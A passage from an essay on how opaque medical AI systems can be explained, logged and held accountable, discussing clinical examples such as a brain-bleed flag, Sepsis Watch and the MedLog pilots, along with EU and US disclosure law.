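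Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects to the analogy between opaque models and drugs such as lithium. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but does know which considerations led to the prescription, and could decide against it if the trials had included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can make the same check with an opaque model by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. This is a good reply if the vendor discloses who those people were.

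The comparison with drugs is also weak because a drug's effects usually carry over from one hospital to the next better than a model's accuracy does. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, then couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the problem lies in the model's quality and data, and that explaining each output wouldn't fix it. They seem right, but the example makes London's standard more demanding, because a hospital would need evidence that the model works on its own patients and equipment, and would have to keep checking.

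Blackman and Veerapen think clinical guidelines are a better comparison. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them and can depart from them. Doctors also diagnose by exclusion, settling on a condition once they have ruled out the alternatives. By some estimates, up to two-thirds of patients never receive a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Blackman and Veerapen argue that if none of this prevents informed consent, it's a double standard to say that an opaque model does.

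These comparisons show that a doctor can justify a decision without knowing a mechanism, but in each case the doctor can still point to something that supports the decision. Experts wrote the guideline, and a forum can ask them for their reasons. A doctor who diagnosed by exclusion can list the conditions that the tests ruled out. A bare risk score gives the doctor neither kind of support. So the third step is too strong if it requires the doctor to explain the computation, but it's plausible if it requires only a good reason for giving the output as much weight as the doctor did.

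### When an accurate model leads to worse decisions

London's argument also assumes that patients do better when models are more accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object that this depends on what doctors do with the output. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, so a slightly less accurate one they do understand could help patients more. Hatherley and colleagues add that accuracy matters less for some jobs. In one study they cite, a pathologist was happy for software merely to point out suspicious areas of a slide, since the pathologist would examine them anyway.

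A Danish trial gives this objection some support. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes the trial, in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests without giving a reason. The software was faster than the dispatchers and recognised more of the arrests. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who worked without them. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have made them hesitate, but no study has examined why they responded so little. The software also raised many false alarms, which would be reason enough to doubt it.

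Buijsman argues that opacity is a problem even for people who care only about outcomes. In one of the experiments he cites, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. This is strong evidence that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions, but it doesn't show that opacity was the cause, because the experiment compared two levels of accuracy. Buijsman concedes that the explanations now available usually do little to help people rely on AI appropriately. He thinks this is because they don't yet give people real understanding, and he expects better ones to help. He may be right, but his argument is hard to test until such explanations exist.

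His point about contesting decisions is stronger. A patient who thinks a decision rested on the wrong blood test needs to know what data the model used. If the patient accepts the data but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, they need to know the reasoning, which an accuracy figure doesn't provide. Opacity also makes it harder for the developer to find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again.

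Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical argument on the other side. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but hospitals choose among the models that companies sell, and the most accurate of those may be explainable. The argument also concerns the model's accuracy rather than the accuracy of the doctor who uses it.

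Buijsman doesn't want to ban opaque models. He recommends giving them jobs in which a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model. He describes:

- a sepsis tool that suggests which tests to run, leaving clinicians to make the diagnosis from the results
- a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, and a flag from either led to further tests
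- a health insurer whose software approves straightforward claims and passes the rest to an employee, who evaluates them without AI assistance.

The insurer's arrangement works well because only wrongful denials hurt the customer. If the software wrongly approves a claim, the customer has nothing to contest. In medicine, false alarms and missed diagnoses both usually hurt patients. A hospital could copy the screening study and have a second radiologist read every brain scan on which the software and the first radiologist disagree. But because the software wrongly flags so many scans, this would take a lot of radiologists' time and delay treatment for patients who urgently need t-PA.

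### What the radiologist could say

The radiologist in the brain-bleed case has to justify dismissing a correct flag. The strength of that justification depends on what the radiologist knew at the time.

With a heat map, the radiologist could say, "The software marked this area. I checked it again and took it for a calcium deposit." This shows that the radiologist took the flag seriously, and another expert can look at the same area and judge whether the mistake was understandable. But the map shows only the location. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard distinguish explaining a judgement (describing how someone reached it) from justifying it (showing that it is a good one). Here the justification comes from the radiologist's knowledge of what calcium looks like on a scan. The map could also make things worse for the radiologist, because the tribunal will ask how anyone could have missed the bleed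 if the map marked it clearly.

An error rate would let the radiologist say how often such flags are wrong. Suppose the hospital has checked 1,000 scans, 100 of which showed bleeding. At the 12.65% false-alarm rate in the study of AI services, the software would have falsely flagged about 114 of the other 900. Suppose it also caught two bleeds that the radiologists had missed. If the radiologists overruled all 116 of these flags, they were wrong about two of them, or about one in 58.

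That is a good reason not to treat a flag as decisive. But the same figure applies to every overruled flag, so it doesn't explain why the radiologist saw no bleeding on this scan. It could also support the patient's case, because a 1-in-58 chance of bleeding is worrying when the next step is a drug that makes bleeding worse, and a colleague might have been able to look at the scan within minutes.

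A radiologist with no means of judging the flag could still describe the reading itself, including which images they examined and why the brain looked normal. They couldn't say why they gave the flag so little weight, except that they had no way to judge it. The tribunal should then ask the hospital why it gave radiologists a warning system without telling them how often its warnings were right.

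In all three versions, most of the justification comes from the radiologist's own reading of the scan, because a radiologist can check for blood directly. Chan otherwise thinks doctors must be able to explain their diagnoses, but he allows opaque AI in this situation, which he calls the "co-pilot" use. He compares it to a spelling checker, whose corrections a writer can confirm without knowing how the program found them.

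An explanation is most useful to someone who couldn't find the answer alone but can check it. For example, a radiologist may overlook a small bleed but recognise it at once when a heat map highlights it. This example counters an argument by Blackman and Veerapen about treatment recommendations. They say that a doctor who has other evidence can explain the decision without the model's reasons, while a doctor who has none couldn't evaluate those reasons anyway.

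### Sepsis Watch

Predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are harder to check than a brain-bleed flag. Duke University Hospital nevertheless introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that scored emergency department patients for sepsis without explaining its scores. Mark Sendak and colleagues, who developed and evaluated the system, describe it in *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (2020). Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the scores and phoned the emergency physician about high-risk patients. The physician then decided whether to treat them for sepsis.

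The team tried to make the system accountable through how people worked with it. They defined the problem with clinicians, built relationships with the staff the system would affect, left decisions to professional judgement and kept asking for feedback. As a result, a specific nurse was responsible for raising the alarm and a specific physician for responding to it, and each could question the other.

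*Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Elizabeth Anne Watkins and Madeleine Elish, who had coined the term "moral crumple zone", describes how much the system depended on the nurses. A risk score alone often didn't persuade a busy physician, so nurses looked through the patient's chart for clinical signs that would support the call. The physicians therefore got reasons, but these were a nurse's reasons for worrying about the patient and may have had little to do with how the model arrived at the score.

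In the developers' tests on past patients, the model had predicted sepsis better than the warning scores hospitals commonly used. The 2020 paper, a case study by the people who built the system, doesn't establish that Sepsis Watch improved patients' outcomes. The team also didn't compare it with a version that explained its scores, so explanations might have made the nurses' calls quicker or more persuasive. The study doesn't show how well these working relationships would withstand a tribunal's scrutiny, for example if a patient died after a physician had dismissed a nurse's call. Still, Duke showed that a hospital can use an unexplained model and be clear about who checks its output and who decides.

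### Explaining the decision

Bagave and colleagues give explanation a limited role in accountability. They distinguish three kinds of accountability: for products, such as the data and the model; for the process of developing and deploying them; and for decisions about patients. Audits and records serve the first two. They think explanations are most useful for the third, because explanations help clinicians and developers exchange information. They also want both groups to be jointly accountable for decisions about patients, since the developers' work influences a choice that clinicians usually have to answer for alone.

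The proposal to hold clinicians and developers jointly accountable does not include a test of the framework. Each group may also leave the duty to answer to the other, so they would have to agree in advance on who answers which questions. For instance, the developer could explain why the model missed a type of bleed, and the radiologist could explain how they read the scan.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, also deny that any single method could solve the problem of opaque models. They argue that even an approximate explanation can help a clinician justify a decision, especially when combined with what other philosophers call "institutional explanations". These cover why anyone should trust the company that made the model, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with clinicians during development. A hospital could ask for this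 information before buying the software, even if no one can explain the individual outputs.

McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, argue that doctors have to show that a decision was reasonable given everything they knew about the patient, and that a decision can be reasonable even if it turns out badly. In one example, software predicts that two patients are equally ready to leave hospital. One lives near the hospital and can easily come back. The other lives in a rural area, has poor insurance and tends not to seek care. A wrong prediction is more dangerous for the second patient, so the doctor might reasonably discharge only the first. The doctor would justify treating them differently by pointing to these facts about their lives, since even a perfect account of the model's computation wouldn't justify it.

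McCradden and Stedman's second example is less convincing as a general rule. A doctor asks ChatGPT for possible diagnoses, and they suggest asking whether a similar doctor without ChatGPT would consider the resulting decision reasonable. This test protects patients from invented diagnoses, but if hospitals applied it strictly to every AI system, doctors could never rely on a validated model that detects something they can't, and patients would lose much of the benefit. McCradden and Stedman's broader advice is to treat the AI output as one piece of evidence and consider what it adds to the rest, which avoids this problem.

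They also advise doctors to document the reasons for their decisions. In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist's report could have included the software's flag, the area the radiologist re-examined and the reason it still didn't look like blood.

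## How an AI system's part in a decision can be recorded

A radiologist with a long queue of scans may not write down that the software flagged one of them, or why the flag seemed wrong. Two technical designs would record some of this automatically. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide from an organisation that sets standards for health data, requires a label on every AI-influenced item in a patient's record. MedLog, a protocol from researchers at Harvard and other institutions, creates an entry each time a model runs.

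### A label in the patient's record

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a widely used format for exchanging health records. It divides a record into units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a care plan. The guide works like this:

1. When AI produces or changes any part of a resource, the system that creates the resource must add the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", in a standard place near the top.
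2. If AI affected only part of the resource, the system can also put the code on that part. In one of the guide's examples, it marks a single diagnosis, a bloodstream infection.
3. The system may create a provenance record, which points to the resource and describes how AI was involved.
4. A system that reads the resource must be able to recognise the code, and may then search for a provenance record.

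A provenance record can include the model's name, version and manufacturer, the prompt, and the patient data the model received. In the guide's fullest example, one provenance record covers both a care plan and an interpretation of a laboratory result. It lists the AI system as the author and a person as the verifier. It also includes the prompt and identifies the clinician who supplied it.

All of this detail is optional, so a hospital can follow the guide by using the code alone. The code is the same whether AI wrote the whole report or changed a single field, and it doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the result. As AI helps to write more notes, the code may appear on most of a patient's record.

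*AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by one of the participants, says the project originally aimed to go further and distinguish data that AI wrote, data that AI suggested and a person approved, and data that a person wrote with some help from AI. These differences would matter to a tribunal, because a doctor who approved a suggestion would have different things to explain than a doctor who wrote the note. The post also mentions a complaint from a testing event that provenance records are hard to work with. The records point to the resources they describe, but the resources don't point back, so software has to search for the records. The writer thinks developers just need to learn the technique, but those who are short of time may still implement only the mandatory code.

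The guide may also change. HL7 marks the November 2026 build of version 1.0.0 as "not an authorized publication", and the build already differs from the draft that HL7 put to a ballot. That draft did not make the code mandatory, but it suggested recording each contributor's responsibilities and level of authority. The newer requirements mention human review but not authority, so a provenance record could meet them without showing who could overrule whom.

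In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist's report might not carry the code. The radiologist rejected the software's flag and wrote the report without it, so the report contains nothing that AI produced or changed. The flag itself would carry the code if the hospital stored the flag in the patient's record. But the guide also refers to resources that AI has influenced "in any way", which could cover a report written in response to a flag. If the hospital chose the narrower reading and left the code off the report, a doctor who read only the report before ordering t-PA would see no sign of the software's flag.

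### An entry for each time a model runs

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a system for logging the use of medical AI. It is modelled on syslog, a protocol that lets many kinds of computer send event reports to a central log. MedLog makes an entry whenever a model runs, whether a clinician, a scheduled job or another AI system started it. Each entry has nine fields, though the smallest version, meant for clinics with limited resources, can use as few as three.

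| Field | What it holds | In the smallest version |
|---|---|---|
| Header | An event number, the time the model ran and the version of the protocol | Yes |
| Model instance | The model and its version, with links to its documentation | Yes |
| User identity | The program that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it | No |
| Target identity | The patient or insurance claim that the output concerns | No |
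| Inputs | The data or prompt, or a pointer to a large file such as a scan | No |
| Internal artifacts | Written reasoning, confidence estimates, attribution scores and heat maps | No |
| Outputs | What the software showed to a clinician or patient | Yes |
| Outcomes | What staff did next and what happened to the patient, when feasible | No |
| User feedback | Ratings and comments | No |

Computational explanations belong in the "internal artifacts" field, which is optional even in the full version. If the software shows an explanation to the clinician, the hospital can also store it under "outputs". That would help the radiologist's tribunal by showing that a heat map was available at the time, rather than generated afterwards for the defence.

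The entry is built from a series of messages. The first is sent when the model starts, so the log has an entry even if the model crashes. This message contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages use the same event number to add the output and, perhaps days later, the outcome. When an AI agent calls several models in turn, a shared run number can link the entries.

The "user" in a MedLog entry is whoever or whatever called the model, which may not be the person who acted on its output. In an emergency department, the imaging system might send every head scan to the model automatically. The entry would then name the imaging system as the user, and the radiologist would appear only if the hospital filled in the outcome or feedback fields.

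Hospitals can save storage by logging only a sample of events, or by keeping detailed traces only when something looks risky. A random sample is enough to estimate how often a model is wrong, but it is a poor basis for accountability because nobody knows in advance which patient will be harmed. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that sampling by risk favours cases already recognised as unusual. They also note that MedLog would not record a doctor's use of a chatbot on a personal device.

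### Four pilots

The researchers tested MedLog in three countries.

| Place | What the model did | Days | Patients | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions about patients' notes for a sepsis quality report | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
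| New York | Predicted which patients would miss appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The Bern model, called BEACON, recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes, producing about 1,056 log entries per admission over nearly four days of monitoring. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and across the 212 admissions, 16.5% of alarms did come in the first hour, which was only about 1% of the time monitored. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later had organ failure and those who stayed stable.

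In response, the team stopped sending physicians the alarms from the first hour. This rule, like an alert threshold, determines which patients go unflagged. It seems reasonable, since new patients already get a lot of attention from doctors. But if the model raised an alarm for a patient who deteriorated 40 minutes after admission, a reviewer would need to know about both the alarm and the hospital rule that kept it from reaching physicians.

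The log also showed a problem staff could not have seen at the bedside. BEACON uses lactate as an input, and among patients within eight hours of circulatory failure, its average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors tend to order tests when they are worried, and the model had apparently learned to associate old results with low risk. The score could therefore fall simply because the last test was getting old, and a nurse might think the patient was improving.

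The developers had expected such an effect, but the original tests on past data found only a minor one. Those tests left out periods with missing measurements, when the problem is worst. Doctors may also have stopped testing patients who looked well, and those patients' other measurements may have looked better too, which could explain some of the fall. Still, all of these patients were about to deteriorate, and a risk of 0.01 would have been reassuring. Feature attribution might have shown that an old test result lowered one patient's score, but finding the pattern among patients who needed help took thousands of entries linked to what happened next.

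After a new alarm, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours 74% of the time, compared with 60% at randomly chosen times for the same patients. Noori and colleagues caution that the alarms may not have caused the extra tests, because the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. The same uncertainty affects accountability, since a log showing that a doctor acted after an alarm doesn't establish that the alarm was the reason.

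The other pilots found weaknesses that an overall accuracy figure would not show. In New York, the model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the predictions. In San Diego, a language model answered each question several times, and its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Yet when asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, it gave at least one conflicting answer for 36.6% of patients, and even answers that agreed may have been wrong.

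The Ho Chi Minh City pilot shows the problem with logging only high-risk predictions. The system made an entry only when the predicted probability of severe disease passed 50%, so the log omits cases in which the model stayed below that level and a patient got worse. The alerts went to a study clinician who was not involved in the patients' care, so the logged responses may not reflect how ward doctors would react.

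In all four pilots, researchers used the entries to study a model's behaviour across many patients, not to investigate a complaint or decide who should answer for a particular decision. The pilots provide good evidence that hospitals can keep such logs and learn from them, but little evidence about accountability.

### A record of the brain-bleed case

Someone reviewing the radiologist's decision would want to know when the flag appeared, whether the radiologist had already read the scan, who set the threshold, and why the radiologist overruled the flag. The example record below contains all four, with invented times and scores. The last column assumes that the hospital uses the full version of MedLog.

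| Time | Entry | Which design requires it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The stroke committee sets the alert threshold at 0.60. Its minutes give the number of missed bleeds and false flags it expects. | Neither |
| 9 June, 02:14 | Version 4.2 of the software starts to analyse the head scan. | MedLog |
| 02:15 | The software gives a score of 0.71, flags a suspected bleed and marks a region. | MedLog. The FHIR guide requires the AIAST code if the flag enters the patient's record. |
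| 02:16 | The flag appears on the radiologist's screen. | Neither |
| 02:18 | The radiologist opens the scan for the first time. | Neither |
| 02:20 | The radiologist enlarges the marked region. | Neither |
| 02:23 | The radiologist overrules the flag and writes: "Marked area re-examined. Looks like a calcium deposit." | Neither |
| 02:24 | The treating doctor receives a report of no bleeding, with a note that the software disagreed. | Neither |
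| 02:31 | The treating doctor orders t-PA. | MedLog, when feasible |
| 05:40 | A second scan shows bleeding. | MedLog, when feasible |

The radiologist saw the software's flag before the scan, so they had not yet formed an independent opinion that it could influence. They spent five minutes on the images, looked at the right region and gave a reason that another radiologist can check against it. The treating doctor knew about the disagreement and went ahead seven minutes later, so the tribunal may question that doctor too. If the radiologist had dismissed the flag within three seconds without enlarging the region, the report and the drug order could have been identical, but the tribunal would probably have judged the radiologist more harshly.

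Neither design requires the entries that answer the four questions, though MedLog's time for the output is a close estimate of when the flag appeared. MedLog has room for most of these entries. Many record systems already log which files a user opens and when, and a hospital can attach that information to the "outcomes" field. If the radiologist gives a reason, it belongs under "user feedback", but the protocol doesn't require one. The clocks also have to agree. If the image viewer's clock ran three minutes slow, the radiologist would seem to have opened the scan before the flag appeared.

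The threshold is harder to record because neither design has a field for the people who chose it. A hospital could number each version of its alert settings and include that number in every entry, so that a reviewer could find the minutes for that version.

### Recording the choices of an AI agent

The software in the brain-bleed case produces a single output, but an AI agent may choose several tests before it proposes a diagnosis, and a reviewer would want to see each choice. Decision2Care, the system in the November 2026 paper *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, logs the evidence and the probability of every option at each step. A model estimates the probabilities, and a separate program applies fixed rules to them, such as ordering a test if its probability is at least 0.5. The log also includes the rule.

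In one case, a blood clot in the lungs caused a patient's abdominal pain after an operation to remove the gallbladder. The system put the probability of a clot at 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can see when the clot became the leading diagnosis and which result caused the change.

The researchers ran Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, while agents built on three language models scored between 86.1% and 91.7%. In the main run it made 71 mistakes and was confident about four of them. The researchers traced each of these four to a single imaging report. One ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflammation of the gallbladder, and the system gave that diagnosis although the hospital had recorded pancreatitis. In the other three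 cases, the system gave the correct diagnosis when the researchers reran it without the report.

This is a strong demonstration, because the researchers could test their account of each error by rerunning the decision. But it covers only the four confident errors, and the log doesn't explain why the model gave a report so much weight. The system was also evaluated on the records of past patients, so no clinician had to approve or reject its proposals during their care. Whether clinicians would read the log, and whether it would change their decisions, is still untested. A hospital would also have to add the clinician's own reasons, as in the brain-bleed record.

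### Whether anyone acts on the record

Even a complete record may change nothing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that for companies developing the most advanced AI systems, a record on its own provides answerability but not accountability. The same applies to hospitals, where a log does not help the patient if nobody has a duty to read it.

The objection is a reason to keep the log and connect it to a forum. Rosenbacke and colleagues count correction and institutional change as consequences, along with sanctions. In Bern, the log led the team to change which alarms it sent, and this didn't require anyone to be at fault. But the team was reviewing its own system, and a patient who wants an outsider to judge the hospital needs more than an internal review.

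For AI companies, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a serious bad outcome should trigger a review of the decision, including whether anyone had answered a warning in writing. They also worry about objections that people log only after the decision. In the brain-bleed record, the radiologist entered the sentence about a calcium deposit at 02:23, so it is evidence of what the radiologist thought before the patient received t-PA. The same sentence entered the next morning could have been an excuse.

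Patients also need access to the log. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep MedLog outside the legal medical record, partly to protect privacy. A patient who asked for her record might then not receive the log unless the law gave her a separate right to it. Noori and colleagues also envisage patients downloading their MedLog entries with their other health data, which would be much better for accountability.

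### Logs as surveillance of staff

A log that shows what a radiologist opened, and for how long, also lets managers monitor radiologists. If a hospital counted dismissed alerts against its nurses, the nurses would have less authority in practice.

Noori and colleagues recognise that staff may worry about their professional autonomy. They recommend giving clinicians strong representation on the bodies that govern MedLog and presenting it as a tool for learning. They also warn that people may improve the figures in the log without improving care, for instance by narrowing the criteria for logging. To prevent this, they want hospitals to decide in advance how they will analyse the entries.

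These measures would help, but a hospital can't promise staff that nobody will use the log against them, because a patient with a serious complaint needs to know who did what. As a compromise, the hospital could give managers only totals and release named entries to a forum investigating a particular case. Staff might still distrust the arrangement, especially if the same managers controlled access.

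The log can also be unfair because computers automatically time-stamp what nurses and radiologists do on screen, but not what a committee discusses in a meeting room. A forum that relied on the log alone could therefore turn a nurse into a moral crumple zone. Logging the threshold and the reasons for it would give the forum evidence about the committee too.

### Signatures on unread outputs

The guide's provenance example names a person who verified the AI output. A busy doctor can sign off on an output without reading it, and the record would look the same as if they had read it. That record would also protect the hospital, which could cite the signature as proof of human review.

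In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026), Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues reviewed the literature on the use of AI in obtaining patients' consent to surgery. They argue that a general statement that a human is "in the loop" does not settle who is responsible. When AI makes a prediction about a particular patient, they recommend that the record identify the output the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and how the clinician interpreted it. They did not test whether this makes clinicians read more carefully.

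A written interpretation is harder to fake than a signature, since the doctor has to know what the output was. But a doctor can paste the same sentence into every chart, or have a language model write it. Viewing times help expose the worst cases, such as a report signed before anyone opened the scan. They can't prove that someone was paying attention, because a scan can stay open while the radiologist takes a phone call. Writing out reasons also takes time away from patients, so a hospital might require them only when the clinician and the software disagree or when a mistake would be especially dangerous, both of which would apply to the order for t-PA.

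### Accounts that colleagues give each other

*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on observations of breast cancer care, where staff constantly show one another that their decisions are sound. Much of this is never recorded, and what is recorded can be hard for an outsider to understand.

Researchers observed a UK screening programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram and added brief comments to a shared form. One comment was "BT I think, HRT related", which another radiologist in the programme would understand but a lawyer would not. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel found something similar at a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s. Its files seemed to lack important information, but they were adequate for staff who knew the patients, their colleagues and the clinic's procedures.

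At the cancer team's meetings, a radiologist presented the images, a pathologist described the tissue samples and a clinician proposed what to do next. Others could ask for clarification or correct a mistake on the spot. The clinician wrote down the decision as the discussion ended. The form recorded the technical findings and the decision, but only an outline of the discussion that had tested them.

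Procter and colleagues also describe radiologists using a prototype that marked suspicious areas on mammograms without giving reasons. The radiologists had to supply their own reasons for ignoring a mark. One said the marks were "all on innocent things". Another recognised a false mark because the software had often made the same mistake along the edge of the film. Over time, the radiologists learned where the software tended to go wrong, but this knowledge stayed in their heads and was probably incomplete.

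The paper concludes that AI systems need to explain their outputs because clinicians use those explanations to justify their own decisions. It attributes the prototype's failure partly to the lack of explanations. But the prototype also marked many harmless areas, as the paper acknowledges, which could account for much of the failure. The observations provide stronger evidence that people check each other's work in ways a form doesn't record than they do for this conclusion.

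Procter and colleagues still see a use for records, and propose a "system biography", a searchable collection of the software's past outputs, how staff used and justified them, and the correct answers once known. It resembles a MedLog archive with the optional fields filled in. In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist might have used it to check how often the software had mistaken a calcium deposit for blood. The proposal is untested, and the researchers expect a version that many kinds of staff can search to be hard to design.

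Even a good archive would need people to interpret it. The tribunal would have to ask another radiologist whether "looks like a calcium deposit" was a reasonable description of the marked area. It would also have to ask the staff on duty that night whether anyone had voiced doubts about the reading.

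## What the law requires to be explained or disclosed

A tribunal can question the staff who were on duty, but a patient who only suspects that software played a part depends on what the law requires hospitals and vendors to disclose. Some rules require an explanation of how the model computed its output, one requires an explanation of the system's part in the decision, and others require only a notice that AI was involved.

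| Rule | What it demands | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 15(1)(h) | Computation: the logic behind an automated decision | The person concerned | 25 May 2018 |
| Quebec's Law 5 | Computation: the reasons and main factors behind an automated decision | The patient, on request | 1 July 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Computation, in part: accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | The hospital | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
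| US device exemption | Computation, in part: the basis of a recommendation | The clinician | December 2016 |
| US rules for certified health records | Computation, in part: how developers built and tested a model | Users of the record system | 1 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in the decision | The person affected | 2 August 2026, at least formally |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice | The person affected | 2 December 2027 |
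| California's Assembly Bill 3030 | Notice | The patient | 1 January 2025 |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Notice | The patient | 1 September 2025 |

Most of the patient's questions in the brain-bleed case are about the system's role. Only Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, directly addresses that role, and it probably doesn't cover software that reads brain scans.

### Who can use Article 86

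A person invokes Article 86 against the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, requires the deployer to clearly explain the system's role in reaching the decision and the decision's main elements. This duty applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

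The last condition excludes most clinical software, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III, which names sensitive uses such as sorting job applications. Systems can also be high-risk under Annex I, which covers products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. AI in those products is high-risk if an independent assessor has to approve the product. In Eglovitch (2026), *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the lawyer Nils Lölfing estimates that this makes devices high-risk from roughly Class IIa (the second-lowest of four risk classes) upwards. One of his examples is software that analyses scans to flag disease.

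Annex III includes a few healthcare uses, among them pricing health insurance, public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services, and triaging emergency patients. Similar software can be treated differently. In the European Commission's draft examples, software that invites people to a mammogram and checks their eligibility is on the list, while software that only identifies people who need preventive care usually isn't.

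Emergency triage software may come under both annexes. Eglovitch reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat it as high-risk under Annex I if it is a medical device that needs outside approval. Article 86 requires only that Annex III list the system, and the EU's 2026 amendments expressly provide for systems that fall under both annexes. A patient whom triage software wrongly sent to the waiting room would therefore have a decent argument that Article 86 applies, although the hospital could argue that the Annex I classification excludes it. A patient whose hospital uses a bleed detector to move suspicious scans to the front of the queue might have the same argument, since that is arguably triage too. The law firm Osborne Clarke says that, under the draft guidelines, one module with an Annex III use can make a whole combined system high-risk.

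The start dates also make the right in Article 86 harder to use. The right formally applies already, because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, at the general start date of 2 August 2026. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III. These include the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, which now starts on 2 December 2027. A hospital could therefore reply to a request today that no system is yet high-risk in the legal sense.

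If a high-risk system is already on the market when the Chapter III rules start, the amended Article 111 exempts it from the Act unless its design later changes significantly. A triage program launched in 2026 and never redesigned could therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### What hospitals must receive and do

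Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, known risks and the data it needs. They must also describe any functions that help to explain the output, "where applicable". A supplier whose bleed detector has no heat map would not obviously have to add one, but the hospital would still need enough information to use the flags properly.

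Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from street cameras, the Act generally also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second person's confirmation when the software and the radiologist disagree on a brain scan.

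Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is the closest any of these rules comes to protecting effective authority. A hospital that assigned one nurse to check 135 alerts, or punished nurses for dismissing them, could hardly claim to have given them authority and support. Hospitals that control the system's logs must also keep them for at least six months. Article 26(11) adds a duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but it too applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

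None of these three articles applies yet. The Digital Omnibus set their start at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other Annex I products. It also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that the matching duties under the AI Act can stop applying. That power covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so it may reduce a vendor's duties without changing the hospital's.

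The Commission had wanted to go further and exempt medical devices from most of the Act. Parliament and the Council of the EU rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. A separate revision of the device rules is still pending, and Lölfing told Eglovitch that it would make those rules the main ones for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on it in December.

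### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. For these decisions only, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A hospital might think that neither article applies if a doctor signs the decision.

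In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for details, it disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court reasoned that otherwise the duty to provide the relevant information would fall only on the lender, which would not have it.

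The Court considered how much the score determined the refusal in practice, rather than who had signed it. If a hospital's radiologists almost always confirmed the software's negative results within seconds, a patient whose bleed they missed could argue that the software had made the real decision. The hospital would answer that radiologists have a professional duty to examine every scan, whereas a lender can simply adopt a score. A court might accept that distinction, but the time radiologists spent on each scan would matter a great deal.

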